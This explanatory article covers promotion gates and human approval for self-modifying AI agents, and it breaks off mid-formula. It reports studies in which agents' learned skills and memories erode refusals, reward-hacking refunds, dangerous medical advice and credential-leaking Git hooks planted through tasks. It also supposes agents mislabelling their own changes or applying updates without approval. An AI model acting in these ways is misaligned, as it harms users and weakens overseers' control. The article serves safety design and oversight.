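# Promotion gates for self-modifying AI systems: approval criteria, fixed thresholds and human review

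## What a promotion gate does and what it protects against

A promotion gate is the rule an AI system applies before something it has learned while working becomes a lasting part of how it operates. Most of these systems are agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, and receives the results. An ordinary agent starts every session from the same state, but a self-modifying system's activity changes stored material that shapes its later behaviour.

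That material comes in several kinds. The lightest is memory, such as a note that a user likes short emails or that a test suite needs a certain flag. A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file of steps that the agent loads when a new task resembles an old one. Instructions are standing files that the agent loads for every task, so a line added there affects everything it does. Ordinary code around the model sets the order of steps, the available tools and the division of labour between agents. The deepest kind is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, sorts this material into model, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. It covers systems in which the agent writes, revises or inherits the state that later steers it, and leaves out those that only look things up in a fixed library.

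### From one event to a standing rule

The path from experience to lasting change is a loop, and a small invented case shows each step of it.

1. A coding agent acts. It asks a package server for a library, the request times out twice, and the third attempt succeeds.
2. The agent records the commands, the error messages and the eventual success.
3. Going back over the record, it extracts a learned pattern ("when a call fails, retry it up to three times") and proposes adding it to the standing instructions. The pattern is now a candidate: written down, without effect.
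4. The gate checks the candidate against its criteria. Has the pattern come up in more than one task? Does the agent do at least as well on a set of test tasks with the rule as without it?
5. If the candidate passes, the system promotes it, which here means copying one sentence from a log into a file that the agent loads every time.
6. The agent reuses the rule, perhaps hundreds of times, mostly in tasks that have nothing to do with package servers.
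7. If the rule turns out badly, an operator or an automatic check rolls the system back to its earlier state, which gets harder once other rules have grown on top of it.

Chen and colleagues write this loop as a set of equations in which the selection step always includes the option of making no update. Some research designs lack this step. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common two-part scheme called reflect and promote, in which one module logs lessons from feedback and another writes them into the agent's files. As defined, the scheme has no promotion gate, meaning a separate point at which the system could reject a lesson.

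### The gate and its two errors

In its basic form the gate is a conjunction. For a candidate $c$, with measurements $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$\text{promote } c \iff m_1(c) \ge t_1 \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; m_n(c) \ge t_n \;\wedge\; A(c),$$

where $A(c)$ is true if a person has approved the candidate, or if candidates of its kind need no approval. Designers usually fix the thresholds in code or configuration. For the retry rule they might demand three occurrences, in two different tasks, with no loss on fifty test tasks. The "and" matters: a splendid test score cannot buy off a pattern that came up only once, as it could if the gate added the measurements into a single total.

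In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the classic example of a system that can change itself only if the change passes a test. It is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved from its axioms that the rewrite will serve its goals better than searching further would. Its gate has one criterion, and the threshold is certainty. Nobody can write the axioms for today's agents. Proving that the retry rule helps would require a formal description of the language model, every server it might call and what its users want, and some beneficial changes would have no proof at all. Builders therefore run the changed system, measure how it performs and accept evidence instead of proof.

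Misleading evidence can cause a false promotion, which accepts a useless or harmful candidate, or a missed improvement, which rejects one that would have helped. When a candidate must meet every criterion, adding a criterion can only shrink the set that passes, so each addition protects against false promotions at some risk of missed improvements. How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on whether the criteria err independently, which the gate's formula does not show. Suppose that ten candidates in a hundred would really help, and that a gate has three criteria, each of which passes a good candidate 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If the criteria err independently, about seven of the ten good candidates pass ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$), along with two or three of the ninety bad ones ($0.3^3 = 0.027$), so roughly one promotion in four is false. If the same three criteria all draw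 on the same run, so that they pass or fail together, nine good candidates pass along with 27 bad ones, and three promotions in four are false.

The two errors also differ in the harm they do. A missed improvement leaves the agent no worse than before, and a real pattern will probably turn up again. A false promotion does damage each time the agent reuses the change, until somebody notices.

### Usefulness and authorization

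Most natural gate criteria measure whether the candidate works. Chen and colleagues argue that a gate must also establish that the change is authorized, a principle they state as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion." In their notation, each candidate has a usefulness score, $\hat{u}$, which the system's current evaluator assigns, and a separate authorization condition, $c$, which stands for the safety and permission evidence needed before the change takes effect.

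The retry rule, for example, was scored on a download, so its score is evidence only about downloads, where a needless extra attempt wastes a few seconds. In the standing instructions, the rule also applies to payments, and an agent that repeats a payment because the confirmation got lost may charge a customer three times.

Chen and colleagues describe promotion as a change in the role of a piece of information, in which a record of one episode becomes more persistent, more general or closer to action. They call the step safe only if four things hold: the authorization covers the new role, the safety conditions that applied to the old context still hold in the new one, nobody has discarded the counterevidence, and a later investigator could trace the promoted rule back to its source. They also separate permission to store information from permission to act on it, so an agent may be allowed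 to save a web page's text as a note but not to follow it as an instruction. They concede that passing the authorization check shows only compliance with the controls written down so far, which may leave out things that users care about.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting changes only for usefulness can make an agent less safe. In its experiment, five language models each received a starting bank of skills on two benchmarks, one of multi-step tool use and one of simulated housework. Each bank went through 100 rounds of revision, in which a separate model proposed edits and only performance on harmless validation tasks determined which were kept. Between the first and last banks, success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. When the agents then received harmful requests, the share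 of runs with at least one action that broke the safety rules rose by 4.9 points, and the share that completed the harmful goal rose by 5.4. Every final bank was less safe than the one it started from. These results are evidence against the view that a good enough usefulness test would also weed out dangerous candidates because dangerous habits tend to be bad habits.

Those skills contained nothing malicious, only sensible advice on calling tools, ordering steps and recovering from errors, which helps with harmful tasks as much as with harmless ones. In a companion test, skills that experts had written by hand had the same effect, raising accuracy on harmless tasks by 8.7 points and unsafe actions on harmful tasks by 12.7 points. A gate that only inspects a candidate's text or scores it on ordinary tasks would therefore miss this harm. To detect it, the gate needs a criterion that tests the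 candidate on requests the agent should refuse. Developers can also intervene outside the gate. When Zhang and colleagues added a guard that checked each tool call before execution, unsafe actions fell by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gains in accuracy.

### Lessons from chance, regressions and misplaced habits

The package server in the example may have recovered by itself between the second request and the third. In that case, waiting would have worked as well, and the agent has drawn a rule from a coincidence. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed a similar failure in a simulated customer-service agent with a memory of its past cases. They ran the agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed steady until it collapsed at round 60. They traced the collapse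 in the logs to a refund the agent had granted on an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60. The agent received a high rating and from then on treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Ten queries are too few to show the exact shape of the drop reliably, but the trigger was a single event, and a gate that simply required a pattern to recur before promoting it would have held this one back.

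The same group filled agents' memories with hand-made records of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance, 40 cases in all, and tested seven models. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models of the time repeated the action that had succeeded before, even though it went against the user's or the business's interest. One medical agent, whose records showed reassurance being rewarded, told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the models made such a choice. The records were designed to elicit these choices, so the 60% figure measures susceptibility, not how often this would happen in actual use.

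A candidate can also contain a sound lesson but make the agent worse at other tasks. Das and colleagues designed the SEABench experiments to detect this. They placed a personal assistant in a workspace of 89 files (emails, calendars, finances, health records) belonging to a fictional user. While it worked through ordinary tasks, it could rewrite one kind of state: its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. They then froze the agent and compared it with an unchanged copy on later tasks. The changed agent completed more of these tasks in eight of nine combinations of model and state. In the ninth, Kimi K2.5 with rewritten tools, its completion rate was 12.5 points lower than the unchanged copy's, because the new tools suited the tasks they were developed on but interfered with others. A gate can detect such regressions only by testing a candidate on tasks other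 than those that produced it.

More often the changed assistant did the later task, but carelessly. Combining details from several records had helped with one request, so the assistant did it for every request, including those from outsiders who weren't entitled to the information. One rewritten tool no longer hid private details by default, and did so only when the caller asked.

Das and colleagues report safety failures in 316 of 720 tests for the changed agents and in none of 720 for their unchanged twins. The zero partly reflects how the tests were chosen, since the procedure searched for tests that the unchanged twin would pass and the changed agent would fail. The count over all the test versions tried in the search gives a better idea of the difference: the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the twins failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). That set is also biased towards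 failures because the search was looking for them, but eight points is still a real gap. Within the 720 selected tests, changed agents failed 56% of the time when the lesson was stored in tools and skills, against 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. This suggests that a gate should have stricter criteria for a change that will run as code than for one stored as a note.

Shao and colleagues found the same problem in tools that agents wrote for themselves. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and could save the tool it had made. It then did a similar job in which a hostile file might exploit a careless tool. Across eight models, agents did 65.5% of the second jobs unsafely. The study did not compare them with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so the figure is better evidence about the quality of the tools than about the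 effect of keeping them.

### Loss of safe behaviour

Outsiders plant some candidates in material the agent reads, and others come from malicious tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Malicious and harmless tasks alternated, and each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session where only the skill library carried over. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when code changes) that sends files of passwords and keys to an outside address, and to save it as the team standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills into their libraries, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 did harm in the new session. Replacing the malicious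 tasks with harmless ones reduced average harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%.

Mao and colleagues counted only harm done in response to harmless requests, so that last number doesn't show that harmless experience is safe. Harmless experience alone can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Shao and colleagues tested for this in three kinds of stored state:

| What changed | How the system changed it | Refusals of requests for harmful code, before and after |
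|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three rounds of distilling strategies from software repair tasks | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow | Twenty rounds of optimizing the arrangement of model calls for coding problems | 36.3% → 5.6% |
| Weights | Training on coding problems that the model set itself | Fell for every model tested |

The memory result, a drop in refusals of 45 percentage points, came from an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model for programming. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought refusals back only to 66.9%. In the workflow case, the winning workflow looked harmless because it only produced three drafts and merged them. But the merging step favoured the more detailed draft, which is the more dangerous one when the request is to write malware. For weights, the researchers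 also ran a separate safety test on two models every ten steps through 200 steps of self-training, and found a slow decline that no single bad update explained. If each update reduces safety by less than a gate's test can detect, every one of them may pass, and only a comparison with the original system will show the loss.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the best-controlled explanation so far of why finishing harmless tasks weakens refusal. Seven models gathered experience from harmless web and household tasks only, with their weights unchanged, and were then given harmful tasks. Compliance rose in all seven. On harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Retrieved memories make the prompt longer, which alone can degrade a model's behaviour, so the researchers removed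 the memories and padded the system instructions to the same length. Compliance fell back to 38% and 17%, indicating that the content of the memories was responsible. In the cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe, the memories were mostly about how to complete a task. Experience from completed tasks contains many ways to proceed and very little about when to stop. Retrieving more such memories at a time made the agent even less safe.

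Zhao and colleagues tried letting the system remember its refusals too. Unsafe compliance stopped climbing, but success on harmless tasks dropped, apparently because the agent had begun refusing those as well.

Mao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a filter that scored each new skill for risk, cut out dangerous passages and retired skills that later led to harm. On the open-source agent OpenClaw, the filter lowered harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of useful work also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that used only usefulness signals reached 8.0% harm and 72.0% completion. This suggests that usefulness is a better guide to safety in some settings than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, though this version left twice as much harm as the full filter. Mao and colleagues recovered most of the lost work by replaying each repaired skill on a few harmless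 tasks before accepting the repair, which resulted in 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion.

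## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

The gate's approval condition, $A(c)$, exempts some kinds of candidate, and someone has to decide which. A busy agent may propose dozens of candidates a day, most of them trivial. If every candidate needed approval, the reviewer would spend most of their time on changes to things like email greetings and test flags, but if none did, the agent could change how it handles payments without anyone having a chance to object.

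Four questions sort most candidates. They work best in this order, because an early "yes" can settle the route.

1. Does the change touch the gate, its tests or its logs? This covers thresholds, the validation set, the code that computes scores, the settings that say who may approve, and the records an investigator would need. If it does, the system may not make the change, however well it scores. The system can file a request, and a person makes the edit through an account the system cannot use.
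2. Does it add authority to act? It does if the agent can afterwards do something it could not do before, or can skip a check that used to apply. New credentials count, and so does deleting the line "ask before sending". A person must approve.
3. Can anyone undo it? Deleting a line from a file is easy, but what matters is what the agent will have done with the line in the meantime. Someone can lay out a report again, whereas nobody can recall a payment that has left the account. If the likely effects would outlast a rollback, a person must approve.
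4. How many tasks or agents does it reach? A change confined to one user or project can go through automatically. One that applies across a single agent's work goes to sampled review: it takes effect at once, and a person later reads a random share of such changes. One that spreads to other agents needs approval, because a mistake would then turn up everywhere at once.

A change promoted automatically doesn't need a person's approval, but it still has to meet the measured criteria, including a test on requests the agent should refuse. The gate should decide whether a person must approve a change by inspecting the edit itself, checking which file it changes, which agents load that file and which permissions differ afterwards. If the system labels its own candidates, it can mark a change to payment handling as a wording fix.

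### Five candidates

| Candidate | Reach | Adds authority? | Can anyone undo it? | Touches gate, tests or logs? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write dates as "7 October" in one user's reports | One user | No | Yes | No | Automatic |
| Save a procedure for running the quick tests before the slow ones | All of one agent's coding tasks | No | Yes | No | Sampled review |
| Add "retry a failed call up to three times" to the standing instructions | Every task, payments included | No | No, a second charge may go through | No | Mandatory approval |
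| Store a key that lets the agent release code to customers | One project | Yes | Only in part | No | Mandatory approval |
| Lower the approval rule's recurrence requirement from three occurrences to two | Every later candidate | Indirectly | Hardly, once other promotions rest on it | Yes | Forbidden to the system |

The retry rule is the easiest of these changes to misjudge because it looks routine and grants no new permission, since the agent could already call the payment service. It needs approval because it would apply to payment calls. A narrower version for one project, "retry a failed download up to three times", would pass automatically because it could waste a few seconds at most. Sorting changes this way therefore gives the system an incentive to keep its lessons close to the evidence, since those lessons can be adopted faster.

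The system is not allowed to lower the recurrence requirement, even if doing so might be a good idea, because it would then be setting its own standard for all later candidates at the gate.

Sampled review can find recurring faults in the gate, but it can't be relied on to stop any particular harmful change. If a person reads one change in ten, a single harmful change has a 90% chance of going unread. If a fault in the gate lets through 22 similar harmful changes, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is about 90% ($1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$). Changes with irreversible effects should therefore not be left to sampling. The other boundaries are matters of judgement, and a hospital might want a person to read everything in the second row.

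### Approval in MOSS and Warp

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on OpenClaw, that rewrites the source code of an agent already in use. MOSS edits the code around the model. This code routes messages and orders steps, so changes to it can affect every task. MOSS collects stretches of conversation that a periodic scan scored poorly or that the user complained about. A separate coding agent then diagnoses the fault, plans a fix and writes it. The same kind of agent, not a person, reviews the plan and the code. MOSS then runs the altered version several times on each failed task, in isolated containers.

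If the verdict is that the failures are fixed, MOSS notifies the user and stops. The live agent does not change until the user gives the command to apply the new version, which is the only decision a person makes in the process. Before deciding, the user can ask to see the plan, the code changes, the logs and the scores.

It is less clear how firmly that decision holds, because the user normally gives the command through the agent, which can run it with its own shell tool. The design, as described, relies on the agent to run the command only when the user has asked, so the agent could run it without approval. After the switch, a supervising program checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds, whether the new version is running and responding. If three checks in a row succeed, the new version is confirmed. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last good version. These checks catch crashes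 but not bad behavior by an agent that still responds promptly. In the group's later paper, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues concede that even with approval and rollback, an adopted version may do worse on tasks that used to succeed.

The published test does not show how well people decide which changes to approve, because the researchers set the consent step to acknowledge changes automatically. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round of changes, but the researchers measured this gain on the same four auditing tasks that had prompted them. The changes added 177 lines across three files. One edit blocks a certain pattern of combined shell commands in all later tasks, and an ordinary user reading the code would have trouble telling whether that block might interfere with other work.

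Warp, which makes a terminal and coding environment for developers, has a person decide whether to accept an agent's proposed change. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes one example. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports failed to add the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start writing a specification. A maintainer commented on the report, naming the label he had expected and explaining why. Later, a second agent, which runs on a schedule, gathered recent comments like this one and drafted the smallest edit to the first agent's skill file that would capture the lesson. It submitted the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the shared code. A person reviewed, approved and merged it, and the sorting agent used the new rule on its next run.

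People therefore take part in Warp's loop twice, when a maintainer comments and when a change is merged, but only the merge is an approval. The comment is evidence, and an agent can draw too broad a rule from a sound comment. Warp advises other teams to keep a person either where feedback is filtered or at the final review, which is looser than its own practice. A team that kept a person only at the filtering step would approve the feedback but adopt the agent's edit without anyone reading it.

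Warp also separates skills, which it changes deliberately, from memory, which its agents write for themselves as they work. Sorting changes by where the lesson is stored is easy to administer, but a remembered "payments often need a second try" could do the same damage as the retry rule. Segner's article is weak evidence that the merge step filters out much, because it is a customer story published by Anthropic, whose models Warp uses, and it gives no figure for how many proposed edits reviewers reject.

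### What approval costs and what it buys

One argument for promoting changes automatically is that waiting for human approval delays fixes. Cai and colleagues built MOSS because deployed agents otherwise repeat the same failures until people ship the next update, and Warp turned to its loop after rewriting prompts by hand had failed to scale. The reviewers' workload also grows quickly. If a company runs 200 agents, each proposing five candidates a day, and a careful reading takes three minutes, reviewers need 50 hours a day for reading alone, not counting time spent investigating doubtful cases. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless edits also tend to stop reading closely, so requiring approval for every change can lead them to approve changes they haven't properly examined. For a change that is easy to reverse, quick detection and rollback may protect users better than holding the change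 for approval.

The argument for requiring a person's approval is that the person may know something the tests don't cover. For example, a reviewer may know that a customer's contract forbids automatic retries, or that two identical charges will trigger a fraud alert, even if nobody at the company has written it down. Automated criteria can also all miss the same problem, as happened when usefulness tests kept skills that made agents less safe.

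A commentary in the National Law Review proposes that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself, and that each highly autonomous system have a named senior person who is responsible for it and can pause it. The proposal is modeled on financial regulation, under which a broker remains liable when its trading algorithm malfunctions. The level of supervision would depend on the system, from little for a model that drafts emails to close, documented oversight for one that may alter its own code.

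Applied strictly, that rule would require a supervisor to review even a change to a coding agent's date format. Deciding which changes need approval, rather than which systems do, makes better use of the supervisor's time. The point about responsibility still applies to changes approved automatically, because someone decided which changes could skip human review. That person can be required to justify the decision in writing beforehand and attach the tests. Medical device regulation in the United States already works this way.

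### Approving a plan in advance: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes many medical devices before sale, and manufacturers must normally submit a device again if they make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a scanner better than software that the manufacturer wants to retrain as data arrive. Section 360e-4 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in December 2022, therefore lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan, and changes consistent with that plan need no new submission.

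The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition listed the same three parts and described what each should contain.

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also states how often they will happen, whether they will apply to every device or vary by hospital or patient, and whether software will install them automatically.
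- The modification protocol covers data, retraining, evaluation and updates. It fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand and ties each planned change to a particular test. Developers are to have no access to the test data while they build the new version.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with those risks.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to cut false alarms, provided the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants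 to advertise this. Doctors would value this ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must file a new submission for the claim. This requirement gives legal force to Chen and colleagues' principle that usefulness does not authorize promotion.

Another hypothetical device analyses photographs of skin lesions for a doctor. Its plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The plan does not cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use at home, so both need a new submission. A change that the plan does list also needs one in most cases if the manufacturer departs from the protocol when making it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 edition also explains when a modification still requires a submission.

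The FDA counts failure to meet a prespecified performance criterion as a deviation from the plan. Selling a device that departs from its authorized plan can lead to seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer that decides not to make a planned change has not deviated. A promotion gate should likewise always allow the option of making no change.

Each of the four sorting questions has a counterpart in this scheme. The manufacturer must say how widely a change applies, must generally keep the device within its intended use, and should consider when it would roll an update back. The FDA also expects that a change to the plan itself will generally need a new submission, so a manufacturer cannot use a plan to loosen that plan's own acceptance criteria, which serve as the gate. The agency is willing to consider plans for software that installs changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers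 set clear limits on what such updates can do.

The monitor's sensitivity margin also guards against the kind of slow decline seen in the self-training experiments, because the plan requires comparing each retrained version with the original device. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a later device by showing that it is equivalent to an earlier one, the statute requires comparing it with the earlier device as it was before any changes under the plan.

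This scheme suits a general-purpose agent less well, because nobody can list in advance the lessons it will draw. Its operators can still define a class of changes, such as "formatting preferences for one user that mention no tool and no recipient", and attach tests to it. They can then send any change outside that class to a person.

### Predetermined changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, similarly allows for planned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment,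 and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of those changes and of the technical means used to keep the system compliant as it changes.

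If the provider of a tool that ranks job applications has documented monthly adjustments to how the tool weighs qualifications, with limits and tests for accuracy and bias, those adjustments need no new assessment. If the tool learns to use applicants' postcodes, which the provider did not document, the change may well affect compliance and so count as substantial. If the employer starts using the tool to choose people for dismissal, its purpose has changed.

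For learning systems, Article 15(4) also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later operation, and to address any such feedback loops. Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations in which a substantial modification may arise, which is another reason to deny a system access to its own logs.

Unlike the American scheme, the Act does not always require an outside body to check the plan. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including employment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the predetermined changes need no outside approval. Article 25 also makes a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system responsible as its provider, but it does not make clear who counts as having made the modification when the system learned it while working for that customer.

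None of this is fully binding yet, because the requirements a modification would be measured against do not yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for the products in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products.

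### A whole model as the candidate

Developers face the same decision when the candidate is an entire model and promotion means releasing it to the public. For example, a developer's internal tests might show that a new model does not reliably keep to the tasks and systems its users have authorized. Under the proposal in the National Law Review commentary, a model would need documented approval to build its successor, as well as to modify itself.

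Under the four questions, this candidate would need a person's approval, though the parallel is loose because a company's decision about its own product is not a gate inside an agent. A public release affects a vast number of tasks at once. The developer could withdraw the model afterwards, but could not recall the messages it had sent or restore every file it had deleted. The test result also directly affects the question of authority, because any list of permissions is less reliable when a model oversteps its permitted scope. That failure alone should stop the release, however well the model does its work.

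## Writing the criteria: what deployed gates require

Most candidates are far smaller than a whole model, and published agent software mostly judges them by how often a lesson came up, in how many places, and how recently. Four projects have numeric rules of this kind.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which MOSS is built, has a background process called dreaming. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, this process runs every night at 3 a.m., ranks the agent's recent notes and copies the best into a long-term memory file, which the agent normally loads at the start of each session. SOMA collects records of many agents' runs, looks for patterns in them and proposes policies. SOMA's *Governance Workflow* explains how a proposal becomes "canon", a constraint that every agent in the organization must follow.

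The third rule comes from everything-claude-code, a collection of add-ons for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. One add-on monitors a developer's sessions and extracts "instincts", small habits with one trigger and one action, such as preferring functions to classes when writing new code. According to skills.sh's *continuous-learning-v2*, an instinct first applies to only one project, and promotion extends it to all projects. The fourth rule comes from the self-improving-agent skill, which reportedly moves a recurring lesson into the agent's lasting instructions once the lesson meets three count-based criteria.

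| System | What promotion does | Criteria and thresholds | Does a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, current defaults | Copies a note into long-term memory | Weighted score of at least 0.75; at least 3 recalls; at least 3 different queries; maximum age of 30 days | No, and the process is on by default |
| SOMA, normal route | Turns a proposal into a policy for all agents | Links to supporting records; no minimum score | Yes |
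| SOMA, automatic route | The same | Confidence of at least 0.9; at least 5 agents | No, but an operator must switch this route on |
| skills.sh, instincts version 2.1 | Extends a habit from one project to all | Same instinct ID in at least 2 projects; average confidence of at least 0.8 | One command can promote every qualifying instinct, with an optional preview |
| Self-improving-agent skill, as reported | Makes a recurring lesson a lasting instruction | At least 3 occurrences; at least 2 tasks; within 30 days | Not among the three conditions |

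The gates would treat the retry rule differently. Suppose a single coding agent hits three package-server timeouts in one afternoon, across two tasks in the same project, and a retry fixes each one. The rule meets the self-improving-agent skill's required counts the same day. The instinct stays in its project because no second project has produced it. SOMA caps confidence at 0.5 for any pattern seen by only one agent, so the rule can't take the automatic route. OpenClaw doesn't count the timeouts, and its gate depends instead on whether later searches of the agent's notes return the one about retrying.

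### Which numbers are current

OpenClaw's thresholds have moved several times in 2026. In April, OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)* described a feature that users had to switch on, with a choice of three modes:

| Mode | How often it ran | Minimum score | Minimum recalls | Minimum different queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Every night | 0.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Deep | Every 12 hours | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
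| REM | Every 6 hours | 0.85 | 4 | 3 |

The more often a mode ran, the stricter it was. This may be because a gate that runs four times a day gives a borderline candidate four chances to pass, though the documentation doesn't give this reason.

OpenClaw had removed the modes by July. The July edition of its *Memory* lists thresholds of 0.8, 3 and 3 for the nightly run, the figures that outside descriptions repeat, and still has dreaming off by default. The command for promoting notes by hand used 0.75, 3 and 2, so an operator who used it to preview the night's promotions could have seen candidates that the nightly run would reject. But according to the July edition of OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, the manual command used the nightly thresholds.

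OpenClaw turned dreaming on by default soon afterwards. A copy of its *Memory architecture* from 29 July already describes it that way, and the *v2026.8.1* release notes list both "default-on dreaming" and promotion at "calibrated defaults". The current edition of OpenClaw's *Memory* sets the thresholds to 0.75, 3 and 3 for both the nightly run and the manual command. The often-repeated 0.8 threshold and the description of dreaming as opt-in are therefore out of date.

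The new default probably matters more than the lower score. Previously, someone had to decide that the agent should promote its own notes, but now the gate runs unless someone turns it off.

SOMA's documentation is inconsistent about whether policies can be promoted automatically. *Promotion Pipeline* lists "No auto-promotion" among its rules and requires an explicit human action for every new policy, but *Governance Workflow* describes a command-line flag that promotes proposals automatically. Both pages use sample records from March 2026, so the dates don't show which page is newer. An operator who needs every policy reviewed should assume the flag works and make sure nobody has set it.

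None of these numbers is fixed in the strong sense either. OpenClaw's are defaults that a flag on the manual command can override for a single run.

### What each count is evidence of

Three of the four rules require recurrence, and two set the threshold at three, but they count different things. The self-improving-agent skill counts how many times a pattern occurred. OpenClaw counts how many times a search retrieved a note, so an event that happened once can pass if the agent keeps looking it up. A minimum of three recalls might not have helped the customer-service agent that collapsed after one well-rated refund, because the agent could have retrieved the same record for every later complaint.

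OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* gives a good argument for counting recalls, which is that a note should earn promotion by continuing to be useful, however confidently it was written. An address or a preference needs to come up only once to be worth keeping, and a gate that required three occurrences would miss it. But a recall shows only that a search matched the note. Questions about a server will retrieve a note with the wrong port as reliably as one with the right port.

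Recurrence also doesn't show that a pattern is good. SOMA's example of a harmful proposal is a retry rule that the system draws from accurate records in a business where retries duplicate transactions. SOMA's sample evidence for a similar pattern includes both failed and successful runs. The published scoring adds the same amount for each supporting record and has no term for whether the run succeeded.

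Diversity is evidence that a lesson holds beyond the situation that produced it. How far beyond depends on the unit being counted. Two tasks from one afternoon may share a broken server. Two projects are better, but they often share a developer, which makes them poor evidence about anything except that developer's preferences. OpenClaw counts queries. In July, its diversity signal counted distinct combinations of query and day, but it now counts distinct queries from interactive sessions. If the minimum of three follows the same definition, asking one question on three different days no longer satisfies it. Three rewordings of one question might still pass, unless the software groups them together.

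Recency is evidence that a lesson is still true. A server name from last week is more likely to be right than one from last year, and OpenClaw's recency signal halves every 14 days. But recency rules can miss lessons about rare events. If a billing job fails on the first of every month for the same reason, three failures take about two months to accumulate, so a rule that requires three within 30 days will never promote the fix.

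Confidence is the hardest criterion to interpret because each project computes it differently. An instinct's score runs from 0.3 to 0.9. It rises when the add-on detects the pattern again, when similar instincts from other sources support it, and when the user doesn't correct the behaviour. The lack of a correction is weak evidence, since people overlook some small problems and choose not to correct others. The score falls after a correction or a long period in which the pattern doesn't appear. SOMA computes its score from the numbers of agents and records. Neither project presents its score as a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four out of five such candidates turn out well.

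Agreement among agents is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed, so five agents with the same fault provide no more evidence than one. SOMA requires five agents for automatic promotion, but also warns that a pattern seen in five agents may come from a shared misconfiguration. Its guide tells human reviewers to check whether the agents run on the same code, while the automatic route checks only that there are five.

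None of the four rules measures whether the agent does better with the candidate than without it. They don't require a test score or a test on requests the agent should refuse. OpenClaw does bar notes derived from untrusted sources, whatever their score. Otherwise, these gates measure how well established a pattern is, and its effects become apparent only in use.

### Weighted scores and separate minimums

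OpenClaw combines two ways of using its measurements. It first adds six signals, which can be taken to run from 0 to 1, into a weighted score:

$$S = 0.30\,r + 0.24\,f + 0.15\,d + 0.15\,t + 0.10\,m + 0.06\,c$$

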